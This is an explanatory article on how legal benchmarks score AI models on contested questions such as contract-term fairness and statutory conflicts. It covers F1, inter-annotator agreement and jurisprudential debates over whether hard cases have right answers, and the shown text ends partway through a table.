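# Legal benchmarks where several answers are defensible: contract fairness and statutory conflicts

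## How a legal question becomes a benchmark item

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the questions to an AI system, now usually a large language model, and report how often its answers match the recorded ones. This works well enough for many legal questions, such as whether a contract names a governing law. Other questions require judgement and trained lawyers disagree about them, so the recorded answer is only one of those a competent lawyer might give. Examples are whether a term in a consumer contract is unfair and whether two legal provisions conflict.

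The terms of service of Academia.edu, a site for sharing scholarly papers, let the company close the service and end the agreement "at its sole discretion", at any time and without prior notice. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) marked this clause clearly unfair to the consumer. They marked as only potentially unfair a Dropbox clause that promised notice and listed its reasons: a breach of the terms, a real risk of harm or loss to others, or a free account unused for twelve months.

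A question about statutory conflict uses two texts instead of one. Two provisions conflict when nobody can follow both, or when a lower-ranking provision breaches a higher-ranking one. Suppose a national statute forbids building within 300 metres of the shore, and a regional law allows beach kiosks there if their owners take them down each winter. A kiosk owner could obey both by building nothing, so this pair can conflict only in the second sense, and whether it does depends on what the region had the power to allow. *Clash-of-Leges* (Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, 2026) collects 1,263 real pairs from rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court, which strikes down laws that breach the constitution. Many of the challenged provisions are regional, and 53.85% of those are paired with a state law. The model reads both provisions in full, about 326 words a pair in Italian, and must answer only YES or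 NO.

### From clause to score

Lippi and colleagues collected the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Academia.edu, using the latest versions offered to European customers. Software split the documents into 12,011 sentences. Annotators, the people who label items (in law usually lawyers or law students), then classified the Academia.edu clause as unilateral termination, one of eight types, and graded it on a scale from 1 (clearly fair) to 3 (clearly unfair). They applied the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under article 3, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

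For the basic detection task, the annotators' grades are then reduced to two classes. A sentence is positive if it contains a potentially unfair clause and negative if it does not, so the Academia.edu and Dropbox clauses end up in the same class even though they are a full grade apart. This class is the gold label, the single answer counted as correct in the benchmark. Where several annotators label the same item and disagree, another expert may choose the final label, which is called adjudication.

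*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) reuses the same data under the name UNFAIR-ToS. The model receives a sentence and returns a set of unfair types, which may be empty. The models tested in that paper were first trained on several thousand labelled sentences, but chat models more often answer without such training. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) puts each test sentence in a short template that introduces it as a sentence from online terms of service, asks the question and lists the available labels. For the Academia.edu clause, the answer that matches the label is "unilateral termination". If the model replies that none of the types applies, the item is scored as a miss, even if the model could have defended its answer well, because nobody reads its reasoning.

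Exact matching against a stored answer is also common outside law. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 sentences, 100 of which have the gold label "unfair". These numbers are invented, but the proportion is close to that in the *CLAUDETTE* collection, where 8.6% of the sentences are positive.

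| | Gold label: unfair | Gold label: fair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model answers "unfair" | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model answers "fair" | 40 | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the gold label, here 60 + 870 out of 1,000, or 93%. But a program that answered "fair" every time would reach 90%. Real data have the same problem. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of legal tasks, includes a version of the terms-of-service task in which 3,454 of the 3,813 test clauses belong to the class "Other". Answering "Other" every time would give an accuracy of 90.6%.

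Precision is the share of flagged items that really are positive, here 60 of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of positive items that the model flags, 60 of 100, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) ≈ 0.63

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. Doing so would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which average 0.55 but produce an F1 of 0.18. Lippi and colleagues ran this check on their own data, where flagging every sentence gave an F1 of 0.217 and their best system reached 0.806.

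The F1 calculation does not count the 870 sentences that the model correctly left unflagged. Researchers prefer F1 when positives are rare because many easy negatives cannot raise the score.

With more than two classes, the results can be combined in two ways. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common classes dominate it, while macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On UNFAIR-ToS, the weakest and strongest models that Chalkidis and colleagues tested are 1.3 points apart on micro-F1 (94.7 and 96.0) and 8 points apart on macro-F1 (75.0 and 83.0). Guha and colleagues also give rare classes equal weight by using class-balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class. Under this measure, the program that always answers "Other" falls from 90.6% to 11%, because it gets one class of nine entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

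F1 loses this protection when positives are common. In *Clash-of-Leges*, 632 of the 1,263 pairs are conflicts, about half. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an F1 of 56.41% on the Italian test items. Its precision was 89.19%, so it was usually right when it answered YES, but its recall was 41.20%, so it missed nearly six in ten conflicts. A program that answered YES to everything would have an F1 of about 67% on an evenly split set, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of positives.

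### Agreement between annotators

All four scores are calculated as if the gold label were correct. To check how reliable the labels are, researchers have two or more people label the same items independently and measure how often they give the same label, which is called inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage is misleading for the same reason accuracy is. Two lawyers who each call nearly every clause fair will agree most of the time, even if they never agree on which clauses are unfair.

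Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement one would expect by chance. Take two lawyers and 100 clauses, again invented.

| | Lawyer B: unfair | Lawyer B: fair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer A: unfair | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Lawyer A: fair | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 clauses, so Po is 0.85. Chance agreement comes from each annotator's own totals, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out: for every category, multiply the two annotators' shares, then add up the products. Lawyer A calls 25% of the clauses unfair and lawyer B 20%, which gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. For "fair" it is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Pe is therefore 0.65, and

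κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) describes the numerator as the agreement beyond chance that the two raters achieved, and the denominator as the agreement beyond chance they would have achieved had they agreed perfectly. The lawyers achieved a little over half of that maximum. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

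Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If both lawyers had called half of the clauses unfair, Pe would have been 0.5, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. This makes it risky to compare kappas across datasets with very different shares of positives.

Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement between annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it too is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It works with any number of annotators, even if some of them labelled only some of the items. It can also weight disagreements by size. On the three-grade fairness scale, a disagreement between "clearly fair" and "clearly unfair" can count for more than a difference of one grade.

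Neither statistic shows who is right. Low agreement might come from careless annotators, vague instructions, or questions with more than one good answer, and the number alone doesn't show which.

### What a score is evidence for

If a model reaches an F1 of 0.80 on the fairness items, its answers largely match the labels, but people easily conclude that it also judges fairness well. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Bean and colleagues break the reasoning behind such a conclusion into four parts: a phenomenon that researchers care about, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with evidence of validity.

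*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing for ways a benchmark can fail. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. The fairness items do this by presenting sentences one at a time. Dropbox's terms send disputes to the courts of San Francisco County, which Lippi and colleagues marked clearly unfair. The next paragraph exempts consumers whose home law lets them sue locally, which the researchers marked clearly fair. A lawyer would read the two together, and the researchers note that such an exception might make the first clause fair.

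The other is construct irrelevance, where something besides the ability being tested affects the score. Apart from an ensemble of several methods, the best detector in *CLAUDETTE* used only words, word pairs and parts of speech, and it had an F1 of 0.784. The word pairs that best separated unfair sentences from fair ones included "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the". Recognising such phrasing is useful for the tool Lippi and colleagues wanted, which would save lawyers time in finding unfair clauses, but it doesn't require weighing the parties' rights. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that an isolated score can't justify a claim such as "this model reasons" at all. The claim needs a theory of how the ability relates to neighbouring abilities, and results that support the theory. For contract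 fairness, that might mean checking that a model changes its answer when someone adds the exempting paragraph and keeps it when someone only rewords the clause.

These problems arise for any benchmark, but legal items add another because the label itself can be disputed. Lippi and colleagues say that we can be certain a clause is unfair only once a competent institution has ruled so, for example a national court that has referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Until then, someone has to argue that the clause is unfair, and a court may find it fair. The label on such a clause is the annotators' assessment, and another lawyer might well defend the opposite. A contested item is one on which competent lawyers, given the same materials, defend different answers. When a model's answer to a contested item differs from the gold label, its score drops by the same amount whether it made a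 mistake or took another defensible reading.

### The fixed-answer collections

LexGLUE combines seven existing English datasets. Besides UNFAIR-ToS, its tasks include naming the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state violated, sorting US Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas, and picking the right summary of a cited ruling from five options. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that the collection has no human evaluation. They write that having several legal experts relabel part of it would show how well people do and how far they agree, but would be expensive. They are somewhat reassured that the labels come from official judicial or archival procedures. However, the UNFAIR-ToS labels come from a research team reading contracts.

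LegalBench is larger and broader, with 162 tasks from 36 sources, 112 of them yes-or-no questions. Legal professionals wrote or contributed many of the tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay.

Newer legal benchmarks increasingly grade free text. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from testing for predefined answers to having experts assess open-ended work. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmarks use accuracy and F1 for decision tasks, and for legal reasoning use expert-written rubrics, which are lists of points that a grader checks one by one.

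Guha and colleagues restricted LegalBench to questions with objectively correct answers and said that it does not help with questions where "reasonable minds may differ". Its terms-of-service task asks which type a clause belongs to, not whether the clause is fair, but the gold labels still depend on judgements of fairness. The data come from LexGLUE, where a sentence has a type only if the annotators thought it potentially unfair. A jurisdiction clause that they considered fair is therefore labelled "Other", and a model that answers "Jurisdiction" is marked wrong.

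## Why competent lawyers reach different answers

Some provisions are rules, whose text fixes in advance what triggers them. If a contract requires notice "within 30 days", anyone who has the dates can check whether the notice came too late. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonably long" notice periods, leaves the trigger to judgement. The EU's fairness test is a standard because article 3 of the directive doesn't define good faith or specify how large an imbalance must be to count as significant, so a lawyer who grades a clause has to decide both.

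An experiment by the law professors Klerman and Spamann shows how far judges can diverge under a standard. In 2017 and 2018 they gave 61 US federal judges the papers of an invented lawsuit. A woman had been severely injured while a friend was driving, and an earlier judge had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide whether the award was governed by the law of Kansas, which capped such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

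Some judges decided as a Wyoming court, under a rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. The others decided as a South Dakota court, under a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. For South Dakota, Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both friends lived as the correct answer, because South Dakota's supreme court had chosen it in two earlier cases. The eight versions of the case papers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, but this made no significant difference.

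Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, put the same papers to OpenAI's GPT-5, 25 times for each version.

| Law to apply | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Thirteen judges are too few to measure the rule's effect precisely. The difference between the two states is statistically significant in Posner and Saran's regression but not in their direct comparison.

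A benchmark that used the expected answer as its gold label would give GPT-5 an accuracy of 100% and the judges 52%. Posner and Saran doubt that the judges were wrong so often. The legal text South Dakota follows lists four things to weigh: where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. If both parties live in one state, that state is only "likely" to have the closest connection. One judge who chose Kansas law accepted that both friends had lived in Nebraska but thought this trivial, since the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment had all taken place in Kansas. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong.

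Other judges did make mistakes. This standard depends on where the parties lived at the time of the accident, and the driver had moved since. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in the South Dakota versions, 14 went by the later addresses and concluded that the friends lived in different states. The other 12 may have weighed the same facts differently. But mistakes are hard to separate from differences in judgment. The judge who thought the shared home state trivial also suggested that the driver might have lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which Posner and Saran list in their appendix as a factual error.

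GPT-5's consistency does not settle whether the expected answer is the only good one. Posner and Saran agree with critics that running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times than asking many judges. They also tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which always chose the state where both friends lived. It therefore gave the expected answer every time under the South Dakota standard and never under the Wyoming rule.

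### Other sources of disagreement

Vague law is only one reason lawyers disagree. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) worked with two human-rights experts to classify the causes of disagreement in legal annotation. Some causes lie in the material: legal norms open to several interpretations, confusing accounts of the facts, and missing context. Others lie with the annotators: carelessness, personal views and training, and changes over time in the annotator or the law.

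A vague term has one meaning with unclear boundaries, while an ambiguous text has two or more distinct meanings. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, had law students mark features such as exceptions in 200 provisions of EU regulations. Under one provision, the regulation entered into force twenty days after publication. The next sentence began "However, Article 3(1) shall apply as of 1 July 2017". Some students marked this as an exception and others did not, since a law can enter into force on one date and apply from another.

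Facts or context may be missing. Another provision in the same collection allowed traders to keep selling stocks they had produced and labelled before 12 November 2013. It reads like an exception to a general ban, but the students saw only this provision and could not check whether there was a ban. Some marked an exception and others left the sentence unmarked.

The law may change. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, so a lawyer who applied the cap in 2018 and one who ignored it in 2020 could both have been right. Courts can also disagree at the same moment. At the European Court of Human Rights, most cases go to a Chamber of seven judges, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, which may rule the other way. If a case is never referred, nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled, as Steging and Zbiegień (2025) point out in *Label Indeterminacy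 in AI & Law*.

Lawyers who agree on what the law says can also differ over what justice requires. Only 31% of the judges in the accident experiment chose Kansas law, with its cap, although it was the expected answer in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to cut an injured woman's award by two thirds, and that the South Dakota standard was flexible enough to let them avoid it. The sample is too small to establish this, but two of the three judges who departed from the Wyoming rule openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

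A lawyer who acts for a client starts from the result the client needs. In the accident papers, the side that wanted the law of the shared home state relied on the two South Dakota precedents. The other side replied that the harm in those cases had spread over several states, while here everything had happened in one. Both arguments are respectable. Similarly, an annotator who usually represents consumers may see a termination clause differently from one who drafts terms for platforms.

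Some disagreement is about the task, not the law. The students' guidelines told them to mark references to documents that can be considered law, and one student counted industrial standards such as ISO/IEC 15415 while another did not. Other disagreement comes from plain mistakes, such as relying on the driver's later address.

### What better guidelines can remove

Guidelines are the written instructions that tell annotators how to label. They work much better against some of these causes than against others.

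| Source of disagreement | Can guidelines remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Vague standards | Hardly. They can list factors to weigh, but if they dictate the result, the labels show the guideline writer's view of the law |
| Ambiguous wording | Partly. They can pick one meaning for the purpose of labelling, though a court may pick the other |
| Missing facts or context | Mostly, if annotators get the missing documents or a stated assumption |
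| Changing or differing law | Mostly, by naming a date, a country and a court |
| Values and client perspective | Partly. They can assign a role, such as a neutral judge, but annotators keep their own values |
| Unclear guidelines | Almost entirely |
| Plain mistakes | Partly, through training and a second look |

Xu and colleagues tried to measure which causes of disagreement matter. They used ten of 50 Strasbourg cases to refine the annotation guidelines. For the other 40, two experts read the facts and the list of articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant relied on. For each article, the experts predicted whether the Court had found a violation and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction, which gave 76 pairs of a case and an article. Their agreement on which words to highlight, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.24 and ranged from -0.03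 to 0.56. One expert highlighted 485 words per pair and the other 373.

Xu and colleagues then compared agreement on pairs with and without certain features.

| Feature | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Court's database omitted the allegation, usually because it was a subsidiary one | 0.278 | 0.086 |
| The allegation concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial | 0.260 | 0.150 |
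| The Court listed the case as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| The judges disagreed on the outcome | 0.218 | 0.344 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and better instructions could reduce both. The experts said they needed to know whether an allegation was the main one or a subsidiary one, and which of Article 6's many parts it concerned. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from missing information of this kind.

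Their evidence against the importance of vague law is weaker. They expected less agreement on cases that had divided the judges, but found significantly more. They suggest that the law had settled by the time the experts read those cases, but a split vote may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to pick out the relevant facts. They also report that the experts' highlighting matched better when the experts predicted different outcomes, but their description of how that variable was coded implies the opposite, so it is unclear which result they found. The study had only two annotators. It compared their reasons, and two lawyers can highlight different passages and still give the same answer.

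In the EU legislation study, law students still disagreed after extensive training. Van Dijck and colleagues trained eight third-year students for three months, in more than ten rounds, and revised the guidelines until they concluded that the remaining disagreements no longer came from different readings of them. The students then labelled the provisions independently and reviewed their disagreements without seeing each other's labels. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.69 to 0.73 for obligations, but only from 0.25 to 0.35 for powers, which the guidelines defined as the authority to impose obligations, permissions or prohibitions on others. For rights, it fell from 0.50 to 0.46. One recurring dispute was whether a sentence such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" imposes a duty or confers a power. Van Dijck and colleagues accept that the guidelines for powers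 and rights could still be improved.

The students also disagreed with their own earlier labels when they labelled 20 of the provisions again. On conditional ("if-then") statements, one student who had agreed well with the others (kappas of 0.71 and 0.79) had a kappa of -0.08 with his or her own earlier labels. Van Dijck and colleagues infer that students often found more than one answer justified. Twenty provisions give only a rough estimate, but carelessness seems an unlikely explanation for someone who agreed so well with the others.

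Agreement can be even lower when a standard, missing context and unclear instructions come together. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged whether each of 100 tweets was open to prosecution under Greek, Italian and UK law. Crowd workers had already labelled the tweets as hateful. The annotators were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a person with a master's degree in European law. Cohen's kappa, averaged over the three pairs of annotators, was 0.19 under Greek law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. Under Greek law all three thought 4 tweets prosecutable and 48 not, and they split over the other 48. Under Italian and UK law they split over 33.

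Much depended on whether a tweet incited violence, which is hard to tell from a single short message. One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators saw no clear racial motive in it. The third thought it prosecutable, given when it appeared, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US border with Mexico. Korre and colleagues say that neither view is necessarily wrong, and that the guidelines should have settled whether to consider such background. The annotators also worked from English translations of the statutes and reported spending about three hours reading and summarising the laws of all three countries. The figure of 0.19 is therefore a poor guide to how often practising Greek lawyers would disagree.

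In a small pilot described in *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data* (Ma, Waldon and Nyarko, 2023), experts evaluated the coherence of bespoke contracts, which are written for one particular deal. Even the most highly trained experts differed significantly when they judged a contract as a whole, so more training is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Ma and colleagues argue that the usual annotation methods need rethinking for such work.

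### Whether a hard question has a right answer

Suppose two lawyers disagree even though the guidelines are clear, the context is complete, and nobody has made a careless mistake. Legal philosophers have long argued about whether one of them must be wrong.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases" around it, a feature of legal language he later called open texture. In the penumbra, deduction can't produce the answer, because facts do not come to the judge "neatly labeled, creased, and folded". Someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies, and that decision can be rational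 even though logic does not force it.

If Hart is right, a model that departs from the gold label on an item in the core has made an error. In the penumbra, the label is the annotators' choice, and a model with good reasons for the other choice has not misunderstood the law. Academia.edu's termination clause is probably near the core of unfairness, and Dropbox's, which promises notice and lists reasons, is further from it.

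The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* that year, thought even the core was open to doubt. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that a rule against vehicles was meant to cover memorials. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. If he is right, benchmark labels on isolated clauses also depend on assumptions about purpose and circumstances that annotators may not have written down.

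The American legal realists, most prominent in the 1930s, placed more weight on the people who decide cases. Hart credited them with drawing attention to what actually happens when courts decide cases, which the traditional account treated as a purely logical operation. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier American jurist, wrote in 1881 that "the felt necessities of the time", and even prejudices that judges share with everyone else, had done more than logic to determine the law. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) quotes the passage. The realist critique led to the claim that legal rules and principles underdetermine outcomes, so legal reasoning often fails to produce a single inevitable answer. According to Steging and Zbiegień, scholars in the later critical legal studies movement added that law is a political practice and that existing power relations shape its results.

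On this view, a gold label reflects the judgment of the people who gave it. It may accurately predict how similar lawyers, or a particular court, would decide the question, and a model that matches it may be good at such predictions. But the model has not found the legally correct answer, because the law leaves the question open.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this conclusion, arguing that even a hard case has, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover. His *Law's Empire* (1986) describes interpretation as a search for the principles that justify the practice of law, so a judge who goes beyond the wording of a rule is still looking for what the law requires. Dworkin illustrated the method with Hercules, an imaginary judge of superhuman ability and patience.

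If Dworkin is right, every well-formed item has a correct label, and when two annotators give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong. But it may be unclear which one, because neither the annotators nor the expert who adjudicates between them has the abilities of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge. Even a unanimous label could be wrong, and a model that departs from it may have found the right answer. Hart and Dworkin disagree about what a contested label is, but both give reasons to examine the arguments before treating a mismatch with it as an error.

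### How much of the law is contested

Hart thought the realists exaggerated how often the law is unclear. He accepted that some applications of a law fall in the penumbra. But according to course notes from Pomona College, he replied that most laws apply quite clearly, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow.

Heydari and Leowald develop the point for legal AI by distinguishing questions that leave no room for competing interpretations, such as deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references between statutes, from questions that call for judgement, such as whether conduct was reasonable or a measure proportionate. Their proposal to check legal reasoning by computer is stronger if the first group is large, but they do not count how many questions belong to it. The EU legislation study still fits the distinction. On their first pass, the students reached a Cohen's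 kappa of 0.91 for references to other laws and 0.85 for quantities, far above their agreement on powers.

Court decisions can also reduce the number of contested cases. Heydari and Leowald describe an account by the philosopher John Horty, in which a precedent ranks the reasons for and against applying a word. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because the danger its motorised speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then hold that a motorised scooter posing the same danger is also a vehicle. It must hold that a child's tricycle is not one, since the only reason that applies, recreational use, favours letting it in. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court may decide either way, and its decision will bind later ones. Similarly, a ruling that a certain kind of termination clause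 is unfair would settle many similar clauses, but not those with a new feature.

Even if only a small part of the law is contested, a benchmark can contain a much larger share of contested items, depending on how researchers choose them. Most sentences in a platform's terms of service raise no question of fairness, so a benchmark built from whole documents includes many easy items. The pairs in *Clash-of-Leges* all come from disputes that reached Italy's Constitutional Court, and people seldom take a question that far if the answer is obvious to both sides. Posner and Saran similarly point out that most cases end without a published opinion, so the published ones are an imperfect sample of litigation. Korre and colleagues started with tweets that crowd workers had found hateful, which left out the many harmless ones that any lawyer would have cleared, and their annotators disagreed on between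 a third and a half of the tweets they reviewed.

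## How unfair contract terms are labelled

### The legal test

Most fairness labels in legal benchmarks rest on one European law, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), whose current wording is on EUR-Lex. Article 3 applies its test of good faith and significant imbalance only to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Terms that a business drafted in advance always count as not negotiated, and a business that claims a term was negotiated has to prove it. Arguments about online terms of service are therefore about good faith and the size of the imbalance.

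A recital in *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* describes good faith as an overall evaluation of the interests involved, with particular regard to the parties' bargaining strength and whether the consumer had an inducement to agree to the term. For example, a discount for accepting a harsh cancellation rule could count in the business's favour, but the rule may not mention the discount.

Article 4 also requires a court to consider the kind of goods or services, all the circumstances when the consumer entered the contract, and all the other terms of that contract or of another contract it depends on. The court may not review the main subject matter or whether the price is adequate, as long as those terms are in plain language.

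The directive's annex lists 17 kinds of term that "may be regarded as unfair". The list is indicative, so a listed term can still be fair and an unlisted one can be unfair. Point (j) covers terms that let a business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. A later paragraph exempts changes to open-ended contracts if the business must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. A sentence that lets a platform revise its terms may therefore be fair or unfair depending on the notice that another sentence requires. Member states may also protect consumers more strictly than the directive does, so the same term can be lawful in one country and unfair in another.

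### What a single sentence leaves out

Single-sentence items leave out most of what Article 4 requires a court to consider. In one LexGLUE test sentence, quoted in *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, a company tells EU residents that it offers "this alternative dispute resolution process" but can't offer the European Commission's dispute platform. The model doesn't see the sentences that explain what "this" process is. Under *CLAUDETTE*'s annotation rules, fully optional arbitration is clearly fair and compulsory arbitration is at least potentially unfair, so a careful lawyer would ask for the rest of the contract before answering.

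Lippi and colleagues note that a right for either side to end the contract may be fair in some cases, but unfair if the consumer would lose purchased apps or an email address. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a roughly similar clause among its sample items from a later version of the data. The clause lets TikTok's users cancel their accounts at any time, and lets its owner ByteDance terminate them "in accordance with the terms". The gold label is "unfair", but the item doesn't include those terms, which might require good reasons and notice, or neither.

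Lippi and colleagues had a practical reason to work this way. They divide a consumer lawyer's challenge to standard terms into four steps: finding the documents, searching them for potentially unfair clauses, assessing whether they are unfair, and preparing the case. *CLAUDETTE* automates only the second step, where missing context does little harm because a lawyer reads the contract afterwards. Missing context matters much more when a benchmark treats the flag as the legal assessment in the third step.

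Giving the model more context would not necessarily raise its score either. Lippi and colleagues also tested systems that took the order of sentences in a document into account. The better one had an F1 of 0.772, against 0.784 for the comparable system that read each sentence separately. The methods of the time may explain this. But the annotators had also graded each paragraph separately, even where one paragraph qualified another, so a model could lose points for letting an exception in the next paragraph change its answer.

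### The grading rules in CLAUDETTE

The annotators looked for eight types of clause. Five came from earlier legal research on online services, and Lippi and colleagues added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using", in which a consumer accepts the terms just by using the service. The table gives their rules for scoring each type as 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair), and the number of clauses they counted.

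| Type | Clauses | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limitation of liability | 296 | Confirms liability that the law does not let the provider exclude | Excludes broad kinds of loss, or applies "to the fullest extent" the law permits | Excludes liability for injury, intentional damage or gross negligence |
| Unilateral termination | 236 | No rule given | Lists reasons | Any time, for any or no reason, or without notice |
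| Unilateral change | 188 | Never | Always | Never |
| Content removal | 118 | No rule given | Lists conditions | At the provider's full discretion, or without notice |
| Contract by using | 117 | Never | Always | Never |
| Choice of law | 70 | Law of the consumer's home country | Any other law | Never |
| Jurisdiction | 68 | Courts where the consumer lives | No rule given | Courts elsewhere |
| Arbitration | 44 | Fully optional (no examples found) | Other arbitration clauses | Outside the consumer's home country, or not based on law |

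These rules probably made the labels more consistent, but they also replaced part of the legal assessment. In one clause, Twitter reserves the right to limit use and storage "at our sole discretion at any time". In another, it may revise its terms but promises that changes will not be retroactive and that the current version will always be on its website. Both clauses get a 2 because the rules give every change clause a 2. A lawyer who applied the directive to them might well rate them differently.

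Grade 2 also covers different kinds of doubt. Lippi and colleagues always gave it to change clauses because, in their account, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on them, although the annex supports treating them as unfair. They gave it to foreign-law clauses because the answer depends on facts the clause doesn't contain, such as how well the chosen law protects consumers. By contrast, many of the 3s have firm legal backing. The grade for jurisdiction clauses follows the Court's *Océano* judgment, and the grade for excluding liability for injury follows the annex.

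The middle grade, 2, is the closest the dataset comes to marking contested items, and it is common. The two types that always receive a 2 make up 305 of the 1,137 clauses in the table, and some clauses of other types also receive it. The grades date from 2018. If the Court has since ruled on one of these types, the reason for the 2 no longer applies, but the label is unchanged.

Negative labels are ambiguous too, because a sentence gets one if the annotators graded its clause clearly fair or if it contains none of the eight types. Automatic renewal is not among the eight, although point (h) of the annex covers contracts that renew automatically when the consumer misses an unreasonably early deadline. A model that flags such a renewal sentence could be legally correct but scored as producing a false positive.

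The 2018 preprint doesn't report inter-annotator agreement, so readers can't tell from it how often a second lawyer would have chosen the same grades. The rules would make high agreement easy for some types, such as change clauses, but that agreement would show that both annotators had recognised the clause, not that they agreed on whether it was unfair.

### One clause from contract to benchmark

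Spotify's terms provided that anyone who signed up for the service, used it in any other way, or merely accessed its content entered into a binding contract. The annex lists a related kind of term, which irrevocably binds consumers to terms they had no real opportunity to read before the contract. A consumer lawyer could argue that someone who plays a song has not agreed to anything. Spotify's lawyer could reply that the terms were available online and that the listener can leave at any time, so nothing is irrevocable. Lippi and colleagues gave the clause a 2. They thought there was a good argument that such clauses are unfair, but no decisive authority, since the Court of Justice had never assessed one.

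For their detection task, Lippi and colleagues merged grades 2 and 3 into a single positive class, and later researchers did the same. *When Does Pretraining Help* (2021) describes the positive examples as potentially or clearly unfair and the negatives as clearly fair, although most negatives are sentences with none of the eight types. Chalkidis and colleagues kept the types but dropped the grades when they built UNFAIR-ToS for LexGLUE. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) merges the types as well. It puts limitation of liability, termination, change and content removal into a "substantive" class, the other four types into a "procedural" class, and all remaining sentences into a "compliant" class.

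| Stage | What is recorded about Spotify's clause |
| --- | --- |
| The directive | Nothing until a court decides, in light of the whole contract |
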